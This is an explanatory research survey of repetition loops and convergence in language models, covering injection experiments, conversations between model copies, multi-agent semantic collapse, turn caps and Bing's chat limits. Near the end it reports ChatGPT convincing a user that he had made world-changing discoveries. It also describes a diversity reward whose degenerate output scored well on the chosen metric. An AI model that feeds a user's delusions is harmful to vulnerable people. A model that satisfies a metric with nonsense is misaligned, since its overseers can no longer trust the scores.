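This result follows automatically from the injection method. The program replaced the model's output at step 15 with the injected text, which deleted the old context and started a new run.

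To separate the two effects, Kaplanski also showed the model the injected text for one step but left it out of the next context. The run then continued from the model's own output at that step.

| Process | Injected tokens | Text written into the context | Text shown for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, append rule | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, replace rule | 80 | 92% | 32% |
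| | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarize and negate, replace rule | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Under the replace rule, the rate fell to between 12% and 32%. An injection that overwrites the context is therefore best understood as a reset with a new starting text. It may not even end the loop, since a model that keeps paraphrasing one text can do the same to the injected text. The run would still count as changed because the subject is different.

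The append results suggest that injected text has little effect if it is removed soon afterwards. When the text was visible for only one step, the rates were 36% and 40%, barely above the 35% floor.

Kaplanski repeated parts of the study on gpt-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model. The broad patterns held, but the repeat did not cover the doses or the rates of durable escape, and Kaplanski did not test another company's models. The clusters are also an indirect measure. A second clustering method found only two large groups in the append runs, so some moves among the 12 clusters may have been shifts within one large group. A change of cluster doesn't show that the new text was less repetitive or more useful.

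### A new subject every few hundred tokens

An injection whose effect fades can still help if the software repeats it. *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) tested this on base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Each run started from one sentence, such as a line about a town with two clocks, and continued for 4,500 tokens. The software blocked the token that normally ends a text.

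Without intervention, the main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, soon degenerated. One run repeated "Highly recommended." for two thousand tokens. Most tests therefore added a mild repetition penalty, which divided a token's probability by 1.15 for each time it had appeared in the last 512 tokens, equivalent to a frequency penalty of about 0.14.

The software then injected one of four phrases at regular intervals, in rotation, to start a new subject. One was "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," and the model had to complete the sentence. Claude Opus 5 scored short passages of the model's own text, each starting 32 tokens after an injection, from 0 to 10 for surprise and coherence. The table gives averages over ten opening sentences.

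| Intervention every 300 tokens | Surprise | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no repetition penalty | 0.45 | 2.52 |
| None | 1.60 | 4.40 |
| Paragraph break | 1.47 | 4.50 |
| "And so, as before," | 1.08 | 3.45 |
| New subject | 2.90 | 6.40 |
| Context reset and paragraph break | 2.07 | 5.40 |
| Context reset and new subject | 3.75 | 6.87 |

Compared with the penalty alone, injecting a new subject raised surprise by 1.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the interval and on whether the count included passages the model had copied from itself. A paragraph break had no detectable effect, so the increase came from the new subject rather than the pause. A reset that kept only the opening sentence and the injected phrase worked even better, which suggests that the old text had limited the improvement.

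Injecting old material did not help. When the software injected the opening sentence again every 150 tokens, surprise was only 1.21, compared with 3.02 when it injected a new subject at the same interval. Injecting an earlier passage from the same run gave 1.51. Repeating the opening of a stuck model's text may therefore do little by itself.

Ono Filho wrote down predictions, then repeated the main comparison on ten new opening sentences. The new subject raised surprise by 1.48 points, or by 0.82 when only fresh text counted. On fresh text, it raised surprise by 0.52 points more than a paragraph break did, a difference too small to rule out chance with ten openings.

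The effect also wore off. With injections every 900 tokens, surprise fell from 3.18 just after an injection to 2.00 about 750 tokens later, not far above the 1.60 for the penalty alone.

Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with Kaplanski's finding that unrelated text hardly moved a run. Kaplanski injected finished paragraphs, which the model could ignore, whereas an unfinished sentence forces the model to continue with the new subject. Ono Filho also measured the next hundred or so tokens, while Kaplanski measured the state of the run 14 steps later. Unrelated text can probably move a model out of its loop briefly without keeping it out.

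### Injections that create a longer loop

The four rotating phrases also caused a new kind of repetition. When a phrase came up again, the model often reproduced what it had written after that phrase the previous time. Ono Filho counted a passage as copied if at least half of its 12-token sequences had appeared earlier in the run. With the repetition penalty alone, 27% of passages were copies. With a new subject every 150 or 300 tokens, 65% to 80% were copies, about as many as in the runs with no penalty (67%).

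So the intervention had replaced short loops with long ones. At an interval of 150 tokens, the four phrases take about 600 tokens to repeat, more than the 512 tokens the penalty covered. At 300 tokens, a full cycle takes about 1,200 tokens, and a run of 4,500 tokens contains fewer than four copies. None of the three detectors described earlier would flag that as a loop. The AI judge received only the preceding 600 tokens, so it also missed many of the copies and scored them as surprising.

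Longer intervals between injections reduced the copying to 38% of passages at 600 tokens and 12% at 900. Resetting the context at each injection eliminated the copying. A developer who wants to keep the context should inject a different phrase each time.

Even without copying, regular changes of subject don't produce a good long text. Individual passages looked lively, but together they formed a series of restarts. When the judge read whole runs with the injected phrases removed, no version scored above 2.5 out of 10 for surprise, coherence, development or integration of earlier ideas. Surprise across the whole text scored 0.10 with a new subject every 150 tokens, compared with 1.40 for the penalty alone.

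Three human readers also noticed a drop in coherence that the AI judge had missed. They rated the interrupted passages less coherent than those with the penalty alone (5.7 to 6.3 against 7.7), but more surprising (about 6.4 against 3.6). The passages they read could include the experimenter's injected phrase, which may explain part of both differences.

### Noise in embeddings and activations

Researchers can also add noise directly to a model's input token embeddings or to the activations it computes from them. No published study appears to have tested under controlled conditions whether this breaks repetition loops.

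Related work shows why injecting noise might be hard to get right. *GTS* (2026) studies models that do some of their reasoning in internal states rather than in words, and adds random noise to those states to produce different lines of reasoning. The model explores too few alternatives if the noise is weak, and its reasoning scatters if the noise is strong, so the method trains a small component to choose suitable noise at each step.

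*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) adds noise to the representation of the prompt but not to the generated tokens, which sustain a repetition loop. "Looped" in the title refers to models that run the same layers several times, not to repetitive output.

Adding noise to the model's final scores would add little to ordinary sampling. Adding random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the scores and picking the highest total is mathematically identical to sampling at a temperature of 1. Noise deeper in the network could have other effects, because it can change the stored information used to compute later tokens.

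Targeted changes have more evidence behind them than random ones, as the earlier results on switching off repetition features suggest. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that generate protein sequences. One of its methods zeroes out the neurons whose activity is most closely related to repetition, and another shifts the activations in a direction learned by comparing repetitive and varied sequences.

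### The cost to a user with a task

A change of subject may be welcome in an open-ended story, but a model asked for a proof or a working program needs to return to the task. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested how well models do this. They gave problems in mathematics, science and programming to open reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but started each model's reasoning with text that solved a different problem and had the model continue from there.

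Accuracy fell sharply, by as much as 92% of its original level. When the unrelated text was short, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In 28 of the 30 failures the researchers read from the 70-billion-parameter model, it had carried on with the wrong problem. Yet the large models were almost always right when asked directly whether such text addressed the question.

Simple reminders were not enough to repair the damage. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after unrelated text raised accuracy by 2 to 13 percentage points, and a general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. The test was harsh because the models had done no work of their own before the unrelated text began. An injection in the middle of an answer leaves the earlier reasoning in place, which might make it easier for a model to return to it. The models tested date from early 2025,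 and newer ones may recover better.

Relevant text can be disruptive too. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed the information in a task while models were working on it. Performance dropped by up to 60% when the update came late in the reasoning. When cut short, some models abandoned their reasoning and gave a wrong answer.

Text that resembles the task may be especially distracting. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models became less accurate and used more reasoning tokens as distracting passages became more similar to the question. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar loss of accuracy in mathematics and especially in analogy problems, but not in questions where names made the relevant passage easy to find. This creates a trade-off, because in Kaplanski's experiments only text that resembled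 the run reliably changed its course.

These losses come from models that were working normally. A stuck model has little accuracy left to lose, so the value of an injection depends on how reliably the software detects loops. If 5% of runs loop, the early-warning monitor described earlier raises about seven false alarms for each correct one. The injection then does more good than harm only if the share of stuck runs it rescues is more than about seven times the share of healthy runs it ruins. If nine in ten alarms are correct, the share rescued only has to exceed one ninth of the share ruined.

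An injection that suggests a new approach to the same task may disrupt the work less than one that changes the subject. Ono Filho tried this on a packing problem, in which a base model wrote short Python functions for fitting items into as few bins as possible. Every 300 tokens, the software inserted a comment proposing a different angle, never repeating one within a run. The model wrote an average of 5.1 distinct working functions per run, compared with 1.8 without the comments, but the comments did not improve the best function in each run. Resetting the context at each comment raised the average to 6.6, and the best functions were slightly better than those from uninterrupted runs.

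## Models conversing with copies of themselves, and thirteen attempts to keep them from converging

In a self-interaction, copies of one model talk to each other without a human, and their conversations tend to converge. Every reply comes from the same model as the text it answers, whereas in an ordinary conversation the other speaker regularly gives the model something new to respond to.

Some conversations become verbatim loops, such as an endless exchange of one emoji. In others, the wording keeps changing but the models stay within a narrow range of ideas. A method that prevents one of these problems may have no effect on the other.

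### Where Claude's self-interactions end

The best-known case comes from the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and behavior. It describes conversations in which two instances of the model could talk about anything. In 90% to 100% of them, the instances soon turned to consciousness and their own existence, then to mutual gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often expressed in Sanskrit, emoji or almost empty messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not trained the model for it. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up such experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed this path, though they varied in flavor and in where they ended.

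Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. Most shared a theme, with "consciousness" appearing about 96 times per conversation on average and "eternal" 54 times. One conversation also came close to a verbatim loop. It contained 2,725 spiral emoji, about nine-tenths of the total across the set.

Even when automated safety tests gave the model a specific task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations.

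The writer Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy replies with a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies. If every reply strengthened a tendency by 10%, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. This could explain how a mild preference comes to dominate a conversation, but it remains a hypothesis.

Conversations between later Claude models end differently. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, researchers ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models, starting each conversation with some version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

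| Model | Characteristic ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Cosmic affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular discussion of being unable to end | 55% |

The cosmic ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centered on uncertainty, typically about its own experience, and half of Claude Haiku 4.5's were about the conversation itself. Some pairs began by inventing a small task to work on together but dropped it within a few turns.

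In one example, two instances of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One said it would send no more echoes, the other thanked it and called this the last word, and the exchange continued with a turtle emoji. The experimental setup probably contributes to such endings. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview tends to wind down conversations with users early, but here the software prompted the models for another reply after every farewell. Opus 4 behaved differently when it could leave, as the next section describes.

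Such endings are hard to detect by checking each message separately, because a message with one emoji contains no repetition. A detector has to compare messages across turns. A search for exact repeats would still miss many of the circular goodbyes, which resemble self-correction loops.

### How far a different partner pulls a model

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested whether other companies' models also have characteristic endings, and whether a different partner changes them. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics with models from six developers, with one speaker supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They turned each reply into an embedding, subtracted the average for its topic, and compared the positions of the final replies.

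Debates between copies of the same model started close together and then separated into regions specific to each model. As evidence, the researchers cite a separation score above one for every model, but the formula cannot give a value below one, even if two models' final replies overlap completely. Their repeat tests are better evidence, because several models returned to similar regions with new random seeds, and models still separated when both speakers had a neutral role.

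To measure a partner's influence, Ko and Geiping drew a line from the point where model A ends with a copy of itself, s(A), to the point where model B does, s(B). If A ends at m when it debates B, the pull on A is:

α = (m − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / ‖s(B) − s(A)‖²

The dot stands for the dot product of two vectors. A value of 0 means no movement toward B's usual ending, and 1 means movement all the way along the line. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and Nvidia's Nemotron had 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67, but in the pairings listed it debated only GPT-4o mini, which is from the same company.

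Some of this pull would appear even without any influence. Two runs of the same model end in slightly different places, so if its reference point s(A) happens to lie far from B, an ordinary second run will look like a move toward B. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the individual values.

When two models debated each other, the distance between their final replies shrank by 24% on average. The change ranged from a 68% reduction for the two GPT models to a slight increase for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Models also moved away from the line between their usual endings by roughly 0.8 times its length, so a mixed conversation does more than average the two models' habits.

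Style also spread from one model to another. An AI judge found far more commentary on the conversation itself in Haiku's debates than in any other model's, which matches the topic Anthropic found for Haiku. Haiku's partners also produced more of this commentary than when they talked to copies of themselves. A different partner can move a model away from its usual ending, but it may bring its own habits into the conversation.

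A model can converge even without a partner. Ko and Geiping cite a study by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that repeated paraphrasing settles into a two-step cycle. In the simplest case, the model rewrites version A as version B, then rewrites B as A. Because consecutive outputs always differ, software can detect this loop only if it compares outputs two steps apart.

### A thousand rounds without a task

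*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of attempts to prevent convergence. Kong and colleagues cite an earlier study of two interacting models, *Convergence of outputs when two large language models interact in a multi-agentic setup* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that groups of models struggle to sustain variety without a well-defined goal.

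Their standard experiment put three copies of one model into a conversation. They told each copy in its prompt that it existed in an infinite space without rules and could take any action, alone or with others. In each round, the copies spoke in random order, and a referee model decided which messages to pass to the others for a reaction. Each copy's context contained recent messages and older ones retrieved from a long-term memory. The temperature was 0.9, and messages were limited to 200 tokens.

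The researchers ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They divided each run into intervals of 10 rounds, turned the text of each interval into an embedding, e(t), and used four main measures:

- Vocabulary is the number of different words used so far.
- Distance from the start is 1 − cos(e(t), e(1)), which compares an interval with the first one. Kong and colleagues call this "within-run semantic diversity".
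- Distance between runs is the same calculation for matching intervals of separate runs.
- The Vendi score estimates how many distinct meanings a sample of text contains, divided by the size of the sample.

The second measure reflects how far a run moves from its starting point more than how varied it is. A run that jumped to a new subject and then repeated one sentence about it forever would score high, while a run that explored many subjects close to its starting point would score low.

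The Vendi score comes closer to what "diversity" usually means. It starts from a table of similarities between m pieces of text. If λ(1) to λ(m) are the eigenvalues of that table, scaled to add up to 1, the score is:

V = exp(−Σ λ(i) log λ(i)) / m

Ten identical pieces have one eigenvalue of 1 and a score of 0.1, which corresponds to one distinct meaning out of ten. Ten unrelated pieces have ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and a score of 1.

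### Narrower meaning without literal repetition

In the second half of the runs, the average distance from the start was only 0.192 and no longer rose reliably. Kong and colleagues call the overall pattern semantic collapse. To check the embeddings, they had two AI judges rate how similar in meaning 200 pairs of intervals were, without seeing the distances. The judges tended to rate more distant pairs as less similar, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. The 0.192 figure is still hard to interpret by itself, because each interval combines thousands of words and long texts tend to look more alike than single messages.

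These conversations were not verbatim loops, which introduce no new words. In the last 200 rounds, the agents still introduced 0.7 new words per 100, about twice as many as random draws from the same vocabulary would produce. Any of the detectors described earlier could fail to flag such a conversation, and a higher vocabulary count would not show that its ideas had become more varied.

The size of the narrowing depends on the measure. Between the first and last third of a run, the Vendi score fell from 0.716 to 0.696, which in a sample of ten fragments is a drop from 7.2 distinct meanings to 7.0. Each fragment was only 16 tokens long, which may be too short to show much change. A separate analysis based on word counts showed a larger drop, from the equivalent of 2.4 topics per interval in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

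To compare the models with humans, the researchers had four models discuss six open questions that people had discussed on Reddit. They compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion. The average distance from the start was 0.507 for the human threads and 0.367 for the models. In samples of 20 passages, the humans expressed the equivalent of 11 distinct meanings and the models five.

A Reddit thread usually has many more than three contributors. Adjusting for this reduced the gap in distance only slightly, from 0.140 to 0.126, and the gap in the Vendi score from 0.313 to 0.225. But most of the gap was probably there from the beginning, since the models' Vendi score fell by just 0.015 between the early and late parts of the discussions.

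A larger comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads supports the same conclusion. The second human comment had an average distance of 0.690 from the first, compared with 0.283 for the models' messages. By message 92, the figures were 0.748 and 0.458. The models moved further during the conversation than the humans did, so much of the difference between them comes from how similar the models' responses were at the start.

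### The thirteen interventions

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen ways to keep the conversations varied. Most tests used three runs of 200 rounds for each condition and model. The table counts the differences from the standard experiment that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Intervention | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
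| Temperature of 0, 0.5, 1.2 or 2.0 | Lower in 1 of 16 comparisons | Lower in 4 of 16 |
| Messages of up to 1,500 tokens | No significant change | Lower in 3 of 4 |
| Six other prompts or sets of personas | Lower in 3 of 22 | Lower in 11 of 22 |
| More varied choice of old messages from memory | No significant change | Lower in 2 of 4 |
| No long-term memory | No significant change | Lower |
| Penalty for resembling recent messages | No significant change | Lower |
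| Three different models in one group | No significant change | Lower |
| Models with weaker safety training | No significant change | Lower in 1 of 2 |
| Weakening the tendency to agree | No significant change | No significant change |
| One, five or ten agents | No significant change | Lower in 5 of 11 |
| Two other agent frameworks | No significant change | Lower in 3 of 8 |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | No significant change | No significant change |
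| Training that rewards diversity | Higher, but only from an early jump | Higher |

Of the 73 comparisons between runs, 32 showed a significant decrease and one an increase. Some of these decreases occurred because a detailed prompt gives every run the same material, which makes separate runs more alike. One prompt, for example, assigned the agents the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper" in a brainstorming session about research. It included an instruction to keep several directions open, but it also gave all the runs a common subject.

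The prompt that most directly demanded variety had more encouraging results. It told each agent to treat its memory as a blacklist and choose a new direction that differed in at least three respects, such as subject, setting and format. The distance from the start rose in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09. None of the increases was statistically significant, but their consistency is a reason to test this easy method with more runs.

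### More words, less meaning

Temperature had the most striking effect. Raising it from 0 to 2.0 increased the vocabulary about 36-fold in Phi-4 and 21-fold in GPT-4-mini, while both measures of meaning fell sharply.

| Model | Temperature | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

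At a temperature of 2.0, the models often wrote fragments of code, unrelated words and several languages jumbled together. Long stretches of random text probably have similar embeddings because none has a clear subject, so the low distances don't mean that the agents kept returning to one idea. Moderate temperatures generally moved runs furthest from the start, but no setting moved them significantly further than the default of 0.9.

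Even at a temperature of 0, runs could differ considerably from one another, because each began with different agent names and identifiers. These trivial differences in the prompt did not make the conversation within each run more varied.

Another method lowered the scores of tokens that would make a message too similar in meaning to recent ones. At each step, the software compared 5 to 15 likely tokens against up to six recent messages. Vocabulary rose again, but in Llama-3-8B the distance from the start fell from 0.144 to 0.110 and the distance between runs fell from 0.214 to 0.108. The lost randomness may account for some of the decrease, because the software always chose the token with the best score, whereas the standard runs sampled at random.

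### Memory and outside text

Removing the long-term memory had a similar result in GPT-4-mini, the only model tested. Vocabulary grew, but separate runs became more alike, with the distance between them falling by 0.178. Perhaps the memory preserved what was particular to each run, and without it the agents fell back on the model's usual patterns. The agents could still see recent messages, so the test doesn't show whether a full context reset, which would delete those messages too, would help.

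The researchers also kept the memory but changed which old messages the agents saw. The software reserved space for older material, left out near-duplicates and temporarily excluded messages it had just used twice in a row. This did not reliably move any model further from its starting point either, and it made separate runs more alike for two of the four models.

To test outside text, Kong and colleagues added unrelated passages to GPT-4-mini's prompts every 30 rounds. The conversation changed course briefly, then returned to its usual range. This was a weak form of injection because the passages never entered the long-term memory. Text that the model saw for only one step also had little lasting effect in Kaplanski's experiments. Kong and colleagues did not test passages that stay in the context or unfinished sentences that force a change of subject.

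### Different partners and less agreement

A group of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 moved no further from its starting point than groups of identical models did, and its separate runs were more alike. This is compatible with Ko and Geiping's results. If models pull one another toward a shared region, a mixed group can move away from each model's usual ending and still converge. But the researchers tried only this one combination and compared it with an average of other groups.

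Copies of one model might also converge because they agree too readily. To test this, the researchers shifted Llama-3-8B's internal activations away from a direction linked to agreement, which reduced the model's measured preference for matching a user's views by 58%. One side effect was that, when asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the model began its answer with "No" and then called the statement a fact. The conversations still narrowed as before, so agreement is unlikely to be the main cause in this model, but this may not hold for the enthusiastic exchanges between copies of Claude Opus 4.

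Two models with weaker safety training also converged, which suggests that convergence doesn't require safety training. These were different models from the ones in the standard experiment, so the comparison can't show how much safety training contributes.

Larger groups used more words but did not consistently cover a wider range of topics. The ten-agent tests lasted only 30 rounds, with two runs per model. Two other agent frameworks, AutoGen and AgentSociety, did not prevent convergence either, although the AgentSociety test lasted just 20 rounds.

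The single-agent test is better evidence about the cause. The agent had no partner to agree with or imitate, yet its text also moved away from the starting point at first and then slowed down, so continuing from its own earlier output was enough to produce this pattern.

Kong and colleagues suspect that the ideas narrow because of the same copying mechanism that sustains verbatim loops. They fed conversations through Llama-3-8B and looked at its induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. In 61% of 759 such cases, the model's top prediction was the continuation that had been most common earlier in the conversation. This shows that the model copies, but not that copying causes the ideas to narrow.

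The evidence from word use is weaker. After 200 rounds, 92% of the words that were common early on were still in use, compared with 17% of the rare ones. Rare words drop out of almost any text, so this comparison needs a human baseline before it can count as a sign of collapse.

### Rewarding diversity until the text becomes nonsense

The only intervention that increased the distance between runs was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a higher reward. At each step, Qwen-7B wrote six candidate messages. The reward for candidate j was:

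r(j) = 0.7 log(1 − s(recent, j) + ε) + 0.3 log(1 − s(early, j) + ε)

Here s(recent, j) is the candidate's similarity to the previous two rounds and to the other agents' current messages. The term s(early, j) is its similarity to the first three rounds, and ε is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The training then compared each reward with the average of all six:

A(j) = r(j) − (1/6) Σ r(k)

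A positive A(j) made similar messages more likely. A further penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its original behavior, but the reward itself did not require messages to make sense.

The distance from the start rose by 0.40 and the distance between runs by 0.26, but the transcripts had turned into nonsense. One run repeated variants of "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of code. Each run repeated different material, so the measured distance between runs was large. When the researchers measured distance from rounds 11 to 20 instead of the first ten, the increase shrank to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant, which means most of the change was a single early jump.

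The formula for A(j) may explain why a model rewarded for being different ended up repeating itself. If all six candidates are equally repetitive, each has a reward close to the average, so A(j) is near zero for all of them. The model then has little to learn from, however poor the rewards are. A test that samples more varied candidates and also rewards coherence would show whether the idea can work.

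This case also shows why one diversity score is not enough. Judged by distance alone, the repetitive nonsense looked like the study's most successful result, but a repetition detector or a simple vocabulary count would have exposed it. In the standard conversations, the vocabulary count was the misleading measure, because vocabulary grew even though the range of ideas was limited.

### How much the null results rule out

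Kong and colleagues conclude that none of their interventions reliably restored broad and coherent exploration. Their experiments support this for the versions they tested but are too small to show that the underlying ideas don't work.

With three runs per condition, even large effects can fail to reach statistical significance. The unrelated passages raised the distance from the start by an estimated 0.05, with an uncertainty range of about −0.03 to 0.13. The upper end is almost as large as the gap between the models and the Reddit threads, although the two comparisons use texts of different lengths. AutoGen raised Phi-4's distance by 0.20, more than that gap, but this was not significant either.

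The significant decreases also call for caution. Three runs form only three pairs, which are not independent because each pair shares a run with each of the others. When the researchers made six runs per model, the average standard error of the distance between runs was 0.033, compared with 0.066 for sets of three. Several of the decreases in the table are not much larger than 0.066.

Most of the thirteen ideas also had only one implementation, often on one small model. Seven ran on only one model, one combination of models, or two models. The intervention tests did not include GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5, the two most capable models in the long runs. The researchers found no sign that convergence weakens in more capable models, but they don't know whether a remedy that fails on Qwen-7B or Llama-3-8B would also fail on a frontier model.

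The lack of a task may matter most in practice. Agents in an infinite space without rules have no reason to leave a comfortable subject and no results showing that an idea has failed. A group of coding agents gets test results and error messages, which add information they didn't produce themselves. The lower rate of the spiritual pattern in Claude Opus 4's safety tests suggests that a task helps, but those conversations also had an AI auditor in place of a second copy, so they don't isolate the effect of the task.

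When agents have a task, the user may also want a narrow range of meaning. Two agents repairing a program should stay on the subject until the program works, so low distance from the start is not a fault, and pushing them toward new subjects would do harm. A better warning sign would be that the agents keep talking while the work no longer changes.

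## Limits on the number of turns

A turn cap is a fixed limit on the number of exchanges in a conversation or steps in an agent run. The software ends the conversation or run when the count reaches the limit, whether or not the model is in a loop. A cap limits how long a loop lasts and what it costs, but it doesn't detect the loop or repair the task.

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difference. Jev, a decision model that picks actions from a list without writing out any reasoning, had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave in a text game. It put the tomato in uncooled, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave until a 100-step limit ended the run. In another run, the software intervened when Jev was about to take the same action in the same situation for the third time, and let a reasoning model choose the next two actions. Jev then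 completed the task at step 34.

With this help, average success on household tasks like this one rose from 78% to 99%. When the software's only help was to make Jev replace a repeated action with its next-best one, success rose to 89%, so about half of the gain came from blocking the repetition.

### What each limit counts

Later turns usually cost more than early ones because the model rereads the whole history each time. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 1.3 million tokens over 50 turns and about 5 million over 100. Discounts for cached text reduce the extra cost. In the coding-agent runs analyzed in *TurnCost* (2026), doubling the number of turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3.

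Different limits stop different loops:

| Limit on | What it can cut short | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in a chat with a person | A conversation that drifts or circles | Repetition within one long reply |
| Turns between copies of a model | Endless goodbyes or emoji | Convergence before the limit |
| Total steps in an agent run | Any loop that spans several steps | A loop within one step |
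| Identical actions in a row | A repeated click or tool call | Alternation between two actions |
| Output tokens | A verbatim or self-correction loop in one reply | Short replies that repeat across turns |

A limit on turns may not limit the number of actions. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) sets a separate cap on tool calls per turn, because one turn can contain a program that calls tools many times.

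A turn limit shortens a self-interaction without changing its direction. The limit may do little harm if the models have a clear goal. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations with limits of five to nine turns.

Many agent systems cap both total steps and repeated actions. *WorldBench* (2026) allows 30 steps per task but stops an agent after five identical actions in a row. The web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) stop when they repeat an action more than three times on the same observation. The observation matters because an agent may have good reason to repeat an action, such as checking whether a job has finished. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends looking for repeats within a window of recent steps, rather than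 only in a row, to catch agents that alternate between two actions.

Reaching a step limit is weak evidence of a loop. *BrowserForge* (2026) classified 100 runs of a small web agent with a 30-step budget. In 29 runs, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times with no effect. Another 8 runs used up the budget without showing any of the repetitive patterns in the classification, and a step limit does not distinguish between the two groups.

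Blocking repeated actions doesn't remove the tendency to repeat them. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused duplicate calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed duplicate calls in 71% of tasks, compared with 70% without the blocker, and solved about as many tasks.

### The Bing Chat cap

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within days users reported off-topic, rude or strange replies. On February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Bing asked the user to start a new topic after the fifth turn. Windows Central's *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic* reports that Bing stopped answering users who reached the daily limit until the next day.

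Microsoft's notice, *The new Bing & Edge*, said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It also said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

These figures don't justify a limit of five turns. If questions and replies count as separate messages, 50 messages are 25 turns, so the 1% figure leaves out conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which the cap also cut off. Choosing a limit also requires knowing at which turn the model tended to become confused, which the notice doesn't give.

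Bing also cleared the context at the end of each session, so its turn limit came with a context reset. Anyone partway through a longer task had to explain it again.

Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day the following week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports that they later rose to 15 and 150, and then to 20 and 200 by March 25. The session limit had quadrupled in five weeks. Microsoft evidently found five turns too restrictive, but these changes weren't a controlled test of whether the cap improved the answers.

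### Break reminders and fresh chats

In August 2025, OpenAI added a softer measure to ChatGPT, "gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks", as 9to5Mac reported. Users can ignore these reminders, so they don't cut off legitimate work. But a break doesn't clear the context, so a user who returns to the same chat continues from the same text.

OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed such a nudge months earlier, after a study of heavy users. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled until reports emerged of severe effects on users.

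Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied one of these cases in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had made world-changing discoveries and that the fate of the world depended on him. The transcripts exceed a million words. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools would have repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

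Adler recommends, among other measures, that companies nudge users to end long sessions and start new chats. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long conversations (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Brooks broke free with help from Google's Gemini. A New York Times passage reproduced by Longreads attributes this to Gemini receiving the whole scenario in its first message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up with Brooks over many prompts.

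This supports the case for fresh chats, but Gemini was also a different model, so we can't tell from this episode how much the fresh context contributed. The episode also differs from loops between copies of a model because a human was part of it. Clearing ChatGPT's context would not have changed what Brooks remembered or believed. A user in that position can describe the same theory in a new chat and restart the spiral. ChatGPT can also store memories of earlier interactions, so a new chat may still carry over information from old ones.

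The wording of a reminder matters too. Some laws require companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't human. In *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee), public health researcher Linnea Laestadius warns that such reminders could make isolated people feel even more alone. A prompt to leave a chat could similarly affect someone who relies on the chat for support.

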